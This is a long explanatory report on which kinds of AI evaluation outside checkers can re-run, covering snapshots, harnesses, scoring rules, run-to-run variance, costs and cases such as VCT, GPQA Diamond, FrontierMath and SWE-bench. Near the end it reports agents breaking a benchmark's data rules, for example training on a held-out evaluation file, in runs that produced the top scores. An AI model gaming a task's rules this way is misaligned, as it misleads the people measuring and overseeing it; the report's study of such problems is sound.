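# Which kinds of AI evaluation an outside checker can re-run

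## What re-running an evaluation involves

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. The companies that develop the most capable models evaluate them before release, particularly for abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They publish the results in documents that most of them call system cards or model reports. The results influence whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards, so the company has a stake in them. For that reason, an outside checker, meaning a person or body independent of the developer, may want to confirm a result. The most direct way is to re-run the evaluation on the same model and see whether the result recurs.

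In September 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model had scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions about practical virology that include images. Human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average as notable, and it counted this one among the evidence that the model may be able to help people with basic scientific training produce known biological weapons. What would someone with no ties to Anthropic need in order to reproduce the 0.58?

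Re-running an evaluation first requires the same model, which is harder to identify than its name suggests. Anthropic tested several snapshots, or saved states from different points in training. It says in the card that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot, but later explains that several scores in VCT's group of tests come from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the usual safeguards, because the model tended to refuse questions about dangerous biology. The paragraph that gives the 0.58 doesn't specify which snapshot produced it. The public gets something different again. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the next version, describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. When the testing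 company Vals AI tested the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to the newsletter The Batch in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. An outsider who asked that model virology questions like those in VCT would mostly have measured its filter. Developers also sometimes change the version behind an unchanged name.

An outside checker also needs the questions. The VCT questions come from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, so a checker probably needs cooperation from someone other than the developer. Sometimes the checker has the tasks but is reluctant to show them to the developer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run them on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it retain their prompts for 30 days.

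Re-running an evaluation also involves the harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. Anthropic had recently updated its VCT software to support newer models' settings for thinking and effort. With the new software, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these shifts as meaningful differences in dangerous capability, which seems fair given that the expert average is 0.221. Still, a checker using the old software could miss the published figure by several hundredths even if nobody had made a mistake.

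The scoring method and the budget have to match as well. The 0.58 is a mean over all trials, so the checker needs the answer key, the number of trials and the rule for scoring refusals. The refusal rule can largely determine a score. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its other biology sets, and it compares models on scores corrected for refusals. The budget covers how long the model may think, how many attempts it gets, and elicitation, which is the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance.

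Re-running some tests also requires the same kind of people as the original run. In VCT, experts provide only the baseline for comparison, though SecureBio notes that they often answer a subset of the questions. In other tests, people are part of the measurement. When chemists probed Mythos 5.1 for help with weapons, two of them rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it a score of 0. With a different third chemist, Anthropic might have reported a different result.

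Published reports seldom give a checker all of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited more than 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed for a re-run, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported, the developers' reports filled in none of these fields, while the outside reports filled in 16.6%. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores diverged by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These divergences may not all be errors, because different settings can also change a score, and a checker would need the missing fields to identify the cause.

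Reports provide even less context. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly they covered several topics. Reports averaged 1.25 on the scope of the evaluation but only 0.35 on the testers' access and resources. Tests that rely on human judgement require further details, which *EvalCards* (2025) lists as the assessment criteria, the instructions to evaluators and the procedure.

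### Kinds of evaluation

An automated question set, such as VCT, is a fixed list of questions. Software puts them to a model and grades the answers against a key or with the help of another model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, notes that these tests run relatively quickly but often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do.

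Agent benchmarks test how well a model works through tasks in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Each benchmark consists of many short tasks, such as fixing a software bug, and a program usually checks whether each attempt succeeded.

A long agent task is a single assignment that would take a skilled person many hours or days, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Each attempt takes more time and money than one in a benchmark of short tasks, so testers make fewer attempts and each one affects the result more.

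A human uplift trial compares how people with and without an AI model perform on the same task. The result is the difference in performance between the groups. The Forum gives the example of novices who simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without.

In expert red-teaming, skilled people search for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. They decide what to try as they go, and the outcome is often a judgement. For example, Anthropic's red-teamers rate a model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer).

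### Four acts that people call verification

A checker who claims to have "verified" a result may have done any of four things. They call for different materials and expose different errors. (A transcript, in the table, is the saved record of everything a model wrote, did and received during one attempt.)

| Act | What the checker needs | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
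| Re-running: carrying out the same evaluation again on the same model | Model, tasks, harness, scoring method, budget and sometimes people | A lucky or unlucky first run; faults in the original set-up; sensitivity to small changes in prompts or settings | A flaw in the design of the test, which a faithful re-run repeats |
| Re-scoring: grading saved answers or transcripts again without running the model | The saved records and the scoring rules | A wrong answer key; a careless or biased grader; a misleading way of counting refusals | The wrong model version; weak elicitation |
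| Re-analysis: computing the reported result again from the raw data | The score of every attempt or participant | Slips in calculation; unexplained exclusions; unsuitable statistics | Wrong scores in the data |
| Reading the method and the reasoning | A full written account | A test that measures the wrong thing; a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence | Any departure from the written account during the test |

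Re-scoring can change a result greatly. Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a setting that passed refused questions on to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the substitute answers included, but 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, which dropped it from second place to 94th. Each figure is correct under its own scoring rule, and a checker with the records could calculate either without running the model again. Re-scoring and re-analysis cost less than a re-run, but the checker has to trust that the records are complete and authentic.

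A re-run can reproduce a result that is of little value. Another test in the Mythos 5.1 card, SecureBio's "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion", requires a model to design DNA fragments that would pass gene synthesis companies' checks and then assemble into a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten viruses, and a checker might well get the same result. But Anthropic doubts that the criteria track whether a design would work biologically. The automatic grading may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would yield no functional virus, and Anthropic plans to drop the test. A checker has to read the scoring rules with some knowledge of virology to find this weakness.

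### The Frontier Model Forum's scheme

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, published *Third-Party Assessments*, which describes three ways outsiders can confirm a developer's results: replication testing, methodology review and holistic review.

In replication testing, assessors re-run an existing evaluation. They may repeat a whole suite of tests with identical prompts and scoring, but more commonly they select results that are surprising, critical for safety, or close to a threshold at which the developer's policy requires action. The Forum says replication reveals faults in the original implementation, unexpected sensitivity to prompt wording, and biases in scoring. It may require a near-identical version of the model and comprehensive documentation, which the Forum acknowledges is "often difficult to achieve".

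In a methodology review, assessors examine the design of the test without running it. They might consider whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. The Forum acknowledges that this cannot catch errors that emerge only during testing. In a holistic review, assessors examine the argument from test results to a safety claim (the Forum's example is "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development") and look for problems such as unstated assumptions and selective use of data. The Forum cautions that documents describe the developer's intended design, which may differ from the system in operation. The scheme has no separate category for re-scoring or re-analysis. Methodology review includes scoring and statistics, but the assessor works from descriptions of them and would probably miss a miscalculated average.

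The Forum states three limits on replication. A comprehensive re-run takes substantial time and computing power. Exact repetition may be infeasible if the techniques would reveal sensitive information or company secrets, or if the developer cannot safely share the infrastructure. Finally, the models are nondeterministic, so the same prompt can produce different answers and some variation is unavoidable.

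The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies whose results an outsider would be checking. They know the practical difficulties better than anyone, but they also benefit if people accept those difficulties as reasons not to re-run an evaluation. An outsider can estimate the cost and the randomness independently, but only the developer can judge whether a technique is too sensitive to share. The scheme is also not binding. The Forum presents it as a description of what members do or have considered, and lets developers decide when to involve outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of the companies' published safety policies, gave one policy 25% on replication by third parties because it contained no explicit commitment to have any evaluation replicated.

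Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI estimated the worst they could do by fine-tuning them adversarially, which means training them further as a malicious user might. The company writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because few organizations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for it.

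### Four questions about any re-run

How far a re-run can confirm a result depends on whether the checker can get the materials, how much the re-run costs, how long it takes, and how much an honest re-run would differ from the original.

Outside testers publish some figures on cost and time. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own collection of benchmarks on new models, lists $26.54 and 44 minutes per task for the November 2026 model on its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. The model produced 275 million tokens of output across the whole collection (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill). At the list price of $40 per million, the output alone costs $11,000. A company or a university can afford that, and software can work on many tasks at once, so the full run need not take 44 minutes times the number of tasks. Work done by people is harder to speed up. For one exercise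 with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's partner Frontier Design Group paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. A checker would have to recruit comparable people before the 16 hours could start, and would also need independent graders for their work.

The answer to the fourth question determines how to interpret a mismatch. Results vary from run to run even when nothing in the test has changed. If a score varies with a standard deviation of *s*, the gap between two runs of the same test has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. Assuming a roughly bell-shaped spread, the gap will exceed 2.8 × *s* only about one time in twenty. If *s* were 0.02, a checker who got 0.53 on VCT instead of 0.58 would have no grounds to dispute the reported score. Small differences in software or settings can widen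 the gap further, as happened with the two versions of the VCT software.

How much variation between runs a checker can tolerate depends on the claim. No plausible variation would bring the score of 0.58 down to the expert average of 0.221. But on one of the card's longer virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, and Anthropic's threshold for notable capability was a score above 0.80. A re-run that scored 0.02 lower would closely match the original measurement but fall below the threshold, which would reverse the finding.

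Some evaluations are expensive to repeat, and others cannot be repeated by an outsider at any price. A richer checker or a public body can pay a large computing bill, but money does not help a checker who needs a snapshot that the developer has deleted or will not share. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily withdrew its latest Claude models, and during that time outsiders could not buy access to them. A developer that is withholding a snapshot can still give permission to use it, which is not possible once the snapshot is deleted. Evaluations that involve people may also be impossible to repeat exactly. The five biologists who spent 16 hours on the crop disease cannot come to the problem fresh a second time. Five others could take their place, but the checker would then have repeated the procedure on a different sample of people, and would have to allow for the differences between the two groups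 before interpreting a different result.

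## Automated question sets

Automated question sets are the easiest kind of evaluation for an outsider to re-run, and people have re-run them often enough to show how the results compare. The main example here is GPQA Diamond, on which Vals AI got two very different scores for Fable 5. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by PhD-level experts. It includes only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

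### Running and scoring a question set

A program inserts the first question and its answer options into a prompt template, which includes instructions for formatting the reply, and sends the prompt to the model. The model usually reasons in writing before giving a letter. The program extracts the letter, compares it with the answer key and records a 1 if they match or a 0 if they don't. It does the same for the other 197 questions and averages the results, so 181 correct answers give a score of 91.4%.

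Some testers put each question to the model several times and combine the attempts into one score. Averaging the attempts measures how often the model is right. The pass@k rule counts a question as correct if any of *k* attempts succeeds, which gives a higher score. Scoring only the model's most common answer usually raises the score too. A checker who averages won't reproduce a score that the developer computed in one of these other ways, even from identical answers.

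To re-run an automated question set, a checker needs only access to the model, the questions with their answer key, and the code that builds the prompts and scores the replies. The checker doesn't have to build a simulated environment or recruit anyone. For many well-known sets, the questions and code are public. Inspect Evals, for example, is an open repository that the UK government's AI Security Institute set up with two research organizations. It held more than 70 evaluations when its maintainers, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), described their first eight months of work in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*.

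Official guidance on such tests is recent. In January 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for comments on a draft guide. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends these tests particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers that builds on the draft. It tells testers to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and every setting. The *Evaluation Cards* audit found details of this kind missing from nearly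 all published results.

### What a run costs

The price of a given score has fallen steeply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that in January 2025 a new OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. For all 198 questions, the cost is about $59 for the first model and 8 cents for the second. The rate of decline depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes an estimate that the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024.

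These figures track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, but a checker has to pay for the particular model whose score they are checking. The release of GPT-5.6 Luna did not make the January 2025 model cheaper to re-run. The results outsiders most want to confirm usually come from the newest models, which cost more. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 20,000 tokens per question, a single pass through GPQA Diamond would cost about $158 at the model's list price of $40 per million output tokens. Ten passes would cost nearly $1,600, which a university department could still afford.

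Staff time can easily cost more than computing when nobody has yet turned a published test into working code. At Inspect Evals, volunteer engineers write this code in five-week cohorts of five to ten under a project manager, and they review one another's work. Later checkers can reuse the code.

### How much an honest re-run varies

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer. In practice it sometimes doesn't, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives batching by the provider as one cause. To use its chips efficiently, a provider processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends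 on traffic. Batch size can change the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Because the chips round as they go, a different order can give a very slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that may be enough to change which one is more probable. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the model may then reach a different answer.

The effect on the score depends on how many questions the model is unsure of. Suppose that it answers question *i* correctly with probability *pᵢ*. One attempt adds 1 to the total with probability *pᵢ* and otherwise adds 0, and a quantity of that kind has variance *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). If the attempts are independent of one another, the variances add up. The score is the total divided by the number of questions, *n*, so

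standard deviation of the score = √(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) / *n*

A question adds nothing to the sum if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the maximum, 0.25, if the model gets it right half the time.

A model that always answers 160 of the 198 questions correctly, never answers 18 correctly, and gets the remaining 20 right half the time has an average score of (160 + 10) / 198, or 85.9%. The sum in the formula is 20 × 0.25 = 5, so the standard deviation is √5 / 198, or 1.1 percentage points. If a developer and an honest checker each make one run, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points and exceeds 3.1 points about one time in twenty. If each averaged five runs, the 3.1-point margin would shrink to 1.4 points.

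Nobody knows the *pᵢ* in advance, but a checker can estimate them by asking each question several times. The assumption of independence is less reliable. If a provider has a technical fault during a run, many answers may get worse together, and the formula will then give too small a figure.

The choice of these 198 questions introduces a much larger error. In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions ("benchmark accuracy") from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions ("generalized accuracy"). In the worked example, if the writers had drawn 198 different questions from the same large pool, each answer would have an 85.9% chance of being right, and the score from one run would have a standard deviation of √(0.859 × 0.141 /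 198), or 2.5 points. Run-to-run variation accounts for about a fifth of that variance, and the rest comes from the draw of questions.

Published error bars often describe this larger error. CAISI gives one model's GPQA Diamond score as 91.4 ± 2.0, and the calculation in the last paragraph gives the same margin for that score on 198 questions. This margin is right for a reader who wants to know how good the model is at science, but too wide for a checker who has put the same questions to the same model. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication by Keller and colleagues, also says that this simple method gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

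The purpose also determines how many repeats are worth running. Abbas and colleagues recommend a trial in which the model answers 100 random questions ten times each. The tester then calculates the average variance among answers to the same question and the variance between the questions' average scores. Once the within-question variance, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the between-question variance, further repeats add little. In the worked example the two variances are 0.025 and 0.096, so five repeats would be plenty. This rule suits someone interested in generalized accuracy, because repeats can't reduce the error that comes from which questions were drawn. That error doesn't arise when a checker is confirming a score on fixed questions, so every extra repeat narrows the margin.

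### How closely re-runs agree

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with published ones for eight models, each from a different developer and all released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The published score for DeepSeek R1 was 71.5%, and Epoch AI measured 71.7%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

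The conclusion is probably right, but the statistical test was lenient. Epoch AI compared each gap with its own standard error of 2 to 3.2 points, which almost certainly includes variation from the choice of questions, even though everyone used the same ones. A gap of 2.8 points would be harder to attribute to chance if it were compared with run-to-run variation alone. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers themselves (Mistral's came from a third party), and six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's. The average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. This is weak evidence of a systematic difference, since seven coin tosses produce six or more heads one time in sixteen. Developers who know which prompts suit their own models would also produce the same pattern without any dishonesty.

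Before accepting a new implementation, the maintainers of Inspect Evals want a leading model's score to fall within 5% of the reference result. They investigate larger gaps, which are fairly common because settings such as the temperature or the version of the service used often go unreported. Contributors run the whole question set if they can afford to. Otherwise, they run a random subset, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the data.

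A 5% tolerance is too strict for small subsets. Suppose a contributor runs 40 of the 198 questions in the worked example and compares the result with the published score for the full set. Those 40 questions may be easier or harder than the rest, which raises the standard deviation of the gap between the two scores to about 5 points. If the tolerance means percentage points, roughly a third of correct implementations would fail, and with 20 questions half would. With all 198, a 5-point gap would be about three standard deviations and a good reason to look for a fault. At 8 cents or even $59 a run, nobody needs to use a subset of GPQA Diamond, though some other tests cost far more. If a developer published its result on each question, a checker could compare the same 40 questions directly, and the standard deviation of the gap would fall to about 3.5 points.

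### Scores that did not match

The best-known disagreement concerns the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed. When OpenAI unveiled o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model could solve just over a quarter of the problems. The next-best model solved about 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and within days Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%.

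Chance can't explain a gap of 15 points. Even if the chance of success in each run had been the same on every problem, which would make the scores vary most, the gap between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 3 points on 300 problems and a little over 4 on 150. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported the discrepancy. The two organizations had probably tested different things. At the December announcement Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had attributed the score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of computation on each problem. The news site BusinessGhana described the 25% as a likely upper bound, from a version of o3 that used more computing power than the one that went on sale. If so, both scores could be accurate. Epoch AI's re-run showed what customers were getting, but it could not confirm or refute the December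 figure, because Epoch AI did not have the December version or the computing power OpenAI had used to run it.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and commissioned the 300 problems at its core, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The tech site The Decoder reported that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Re-running a test on problems a developer already has can't show whether it kept such an agreement, because a model that had memorized the answers would do well both times. Epoch AI had kept a separate set of problems private for that reason. OpenAI had no control over Epoch AI's result, but few other outsiders could have repeated the test because the problems were not public.

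In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond but reached a different result on how the model compared with its competitors. DeepSeek's published results put it about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, while CAISI's wider set of tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The model scored close to Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond (90% to 91%) but was further behind on a non-public portion of the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 (46% to 63%) and on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private (44% to 60%).

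DeepSeek may have reported the tests on which its model did best. The model may also have been trained on some public questions or close copies of them. CAISI's results don't show which of these happened, and differences in software and budget may account for part of the gap on the programming tasks. CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, because it belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, which left it less room to choose unflattering ones. The one score that CAISI reports reproducing was accurate, but a checker who re-ran only that test would not have found the weaker results on other tests.

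CAISI also repeated the GPQA Diamond score to check that it had configured the model correctly on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the same check in July on another Chinese open-weight model. CAISI used a compressed version of that model because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its own users. It reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026 to show that neither the compression nor a configuration error was lowering the scores. It also used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics, without which scores on those tests were 5–10% lower.

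This is sensible practice, and the international guide recommends it. A checker who gets a low score has more often made a mistake than caught a developer exaggerating. But the checker then starts by trusting the published figure. If they keep adjusting the set-up until the scores agree, the agreement is only weak evidence of the developer's honesty. A checker who wants to test the developer has to commit to the settings before seeing the score, or at least report every configuration that failed to match.

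### Where a low price does not help

**Private and hazardous questions.** Testers keep questions private so that they don't end up in training data and inflate later scores, but this also prevents outside checkers from using them. Abbas and colleagues report that every group restricts access in its own way, which makes it hard for Inspect Evals to get results on private sets. Questions about dangerous biology are also kept private because a good set could show attackers what they need to know. Developers rely on such sets in their safety assessments, sometimes in place of trials with people, so some of the most important scores are among the hardest to check. CAISI has a private set of sensitive biological queries for testing safeguards, and its published description omits their number and content.

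The holder of a question set can keep it private and test models itself. NIST began a programme of this kind in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme tests models on data they have not been exposed to, starting with models that handle images as well as text. This protects the questions, but everyone else has to trust NIST's run instead of the developer's.

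Once a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer run any test on it, even one that costs 8 cents. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 can run it for as long as they keep the file.

**Answers graded by another model.** Multiple-choice questions need only an answer key, but many sets ask for written answers, which testers often have a second model grade. CAISI does this when it runs FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style and research-style science problems. A change to either model can then change the score on a re-run. The grader may also mark the same answer differently on different days, which adds to the variation between runs.

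A grader's consistent mistakes are more serious, because a re-run with the same grader repeats them. Suppose a model answers 86% of questions correctly, and the grader rejects 4% of the correct answers and accepts 4% of the wrong ones. The score will be about 83.1% every time, almost three points too low. Using a different grader or having people mark a sample of the answers might expose the problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls for such human checks and suggests using several graders to see how often they agree. Answer keys can also contain mistakes. Epoch AI has started a series of benchmark reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

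**Tests that need a model without its safeguards.** The public can't get the helpful-only versions that developers use to test for dangerous knowledge, but a government body can sometimes test a version with some of its safeguards off. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI compared that model with versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that had their outer safeguards, which are separate from the model itself, switched off. Those versions were still trained to refuse some requests, so even CAISI may have measured somewhat less than the models could do. A university that ran the same questions through the public service would face both the outer safeguards and the trained refusals. With an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, it could use known methods to remove the refusals itself.

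## Agent benchmarks made of many short tasks

An agent benchmark costs more to re-run than a set of multiple-choice questions because the model has to carry out each task. There are also many more ways to set it up, so two testers may run it differently. The most widely used example for programming is SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks requires an agent to fix a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. According to SWE-bench, the project that maintains the benchmark, human annotators checked that each task was clear and solvable.

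### How an attempt unfolds

The agent starts with the problem report and a copy of the project's code from before the fix. Anthropic described a simple harness that it built for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. At each step, the harness sends the model the record of the attempt so far, and the model replies with reasoning and a command. The harness then runs the command and adds the output to the record. This continues until the model ends the attempt or the record becomes too long for it to process.

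A program then runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. One group failed on the original code and should pass if the agent has fixed the problem. The other checks that the rest of the project still works. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

Because the model rereads the record before each step, one early difference can affect everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces a case in which a model tried twice, at temperature 0, to add the same feature to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical in both attempts. The model then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in the first and "Let me check the Django source code" in the second. In the first attempt, it went on to search a single file, and eventually put its new code in the wrong place and broke the file. In the second, it searched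 a whole directory, saw more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

Repeated attempts at the same task diverge early. For one model in a simple harness, the median pair of attempts diverged at the fifth token at the model's usual temperature, and at the 56th at temperature 0. The rounding effects that change answers on question sets are enough to make two attempts diverge, and an agent takes many more steps, over which the differences can grow.

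### How much scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 500 tasks: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in programming) and Mistral's Devstral-2. They tested each model in two harnesses, their own minimal one and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the value the model's developer suggests. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The average attempt involved 31 tool calls and about 426,000 tokens.

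Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap widens as testers add runs, so the standard deviation is more useful to a checker. Across configurations, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, if a developer and an honest checker each make one run, their scores will differ by more than 4.2 points about one time in twenty. If each averages five runs, their averages will differ by more than 1.9 points equally often.

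Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation in any configuration, and increased it in some. For Qwen3-32B in the minimal harness, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The average score can also change. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% in that harness at its suggested temperature and 20.4% at 0. A checker who chose temperature 0 to make the re-run more repeatable would have measured a score 11 points too low without reducing the variation.

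**Three ways to count success.** These scores are all pass@1, the chance that an agent solves a task in a single attempt. Testers usually estimate it from one run, although averaging several gives a better estimate. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent solved a task *c* times in *m* runs, the estimates for that task are

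pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in eight of ten runs. Any five of those runs must include a success, so pass@5 is 1. Only 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no failure, so pass^5 is 0.22.

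DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run (pass@1). In a typical set of five runs, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5), which means it solved 37.4% in some runs but not others.

That share is enough to test whether the variation formula for question sets also works for agents. The formula gives a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points for this configuration, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5. For Devstral-2 in the minimal harness, it gives 1.1 to 1.2 points, and they measured 1.1. The benchmark score can therefore stay stable even when attempts at the same task differ greatly, because each task contributes only a pass or a fail and the 500 results largely average out. By the same formula, an agent that solves 95% of the tasks on average has a standard deviation of at most about 1 point, provided that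 the tasks are independent.

Scores vary more between runs when a benchmark has fewer tasks. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one programming agent five times on 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users. Of the 32 combinations, the agent passed the automatic checks on 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Based on their counts, the pass rate from a single run of all 32 would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

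The extreme case is a benchmark with a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents working code that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They scored each final program by the chance that it ranked a late flight above a punctual one. The starting code scored 0.7148. They made 584 runs in total, including 52 for each of six pairings of an agent with a model. The pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, which is smaller than the typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107). When they compared two pairings that used the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible selections of runs.

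A standard deviation of 0.0107 means that two honest runs will differ by more than 0.030 about one time in twenty. That gap is about as large as the average run's whole improvement on the starting code. A checker could confirm with a re-run that the agents improve the code, since nearly all the runs did so, but one or two runs would be weak evidence for or against a reported score. The variation didn't come from the scoring, since training the same finished program again changed its score by only about 0.0002.

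In ten of the 312 runs in the main comparison, agents broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on a file reserved for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven with the highest scores. A developer who reported the best of many runs without checking for such violations could publish a score that re-runs that followed the rules would almost never reach.

### What a re-run costs

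*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Even at that cost, most configurations were run only once, so the study could measure little of the variation between runs.

The average hides large differences. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, broke down the leaderboard's costs by benchmark:

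| Benchmark | What the agent does | Median cost per task | Highest cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50-task subset) | Fixes problems in software | $3.26 | $32.00 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published computational research | $1.47 | $11.33 |
| Online Mind2Web | Operates websites | $0.92 | $5.37 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | $0.85 | $17.14 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | $0.44 | $3.61 |

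Running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times costs $8,150 (500 × 5 × $3.26) at the median price and $80,000 at the highest price, which was for Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort. These totals assume that the 50 tasks in the subset cost about as much per task to run as the other 450.

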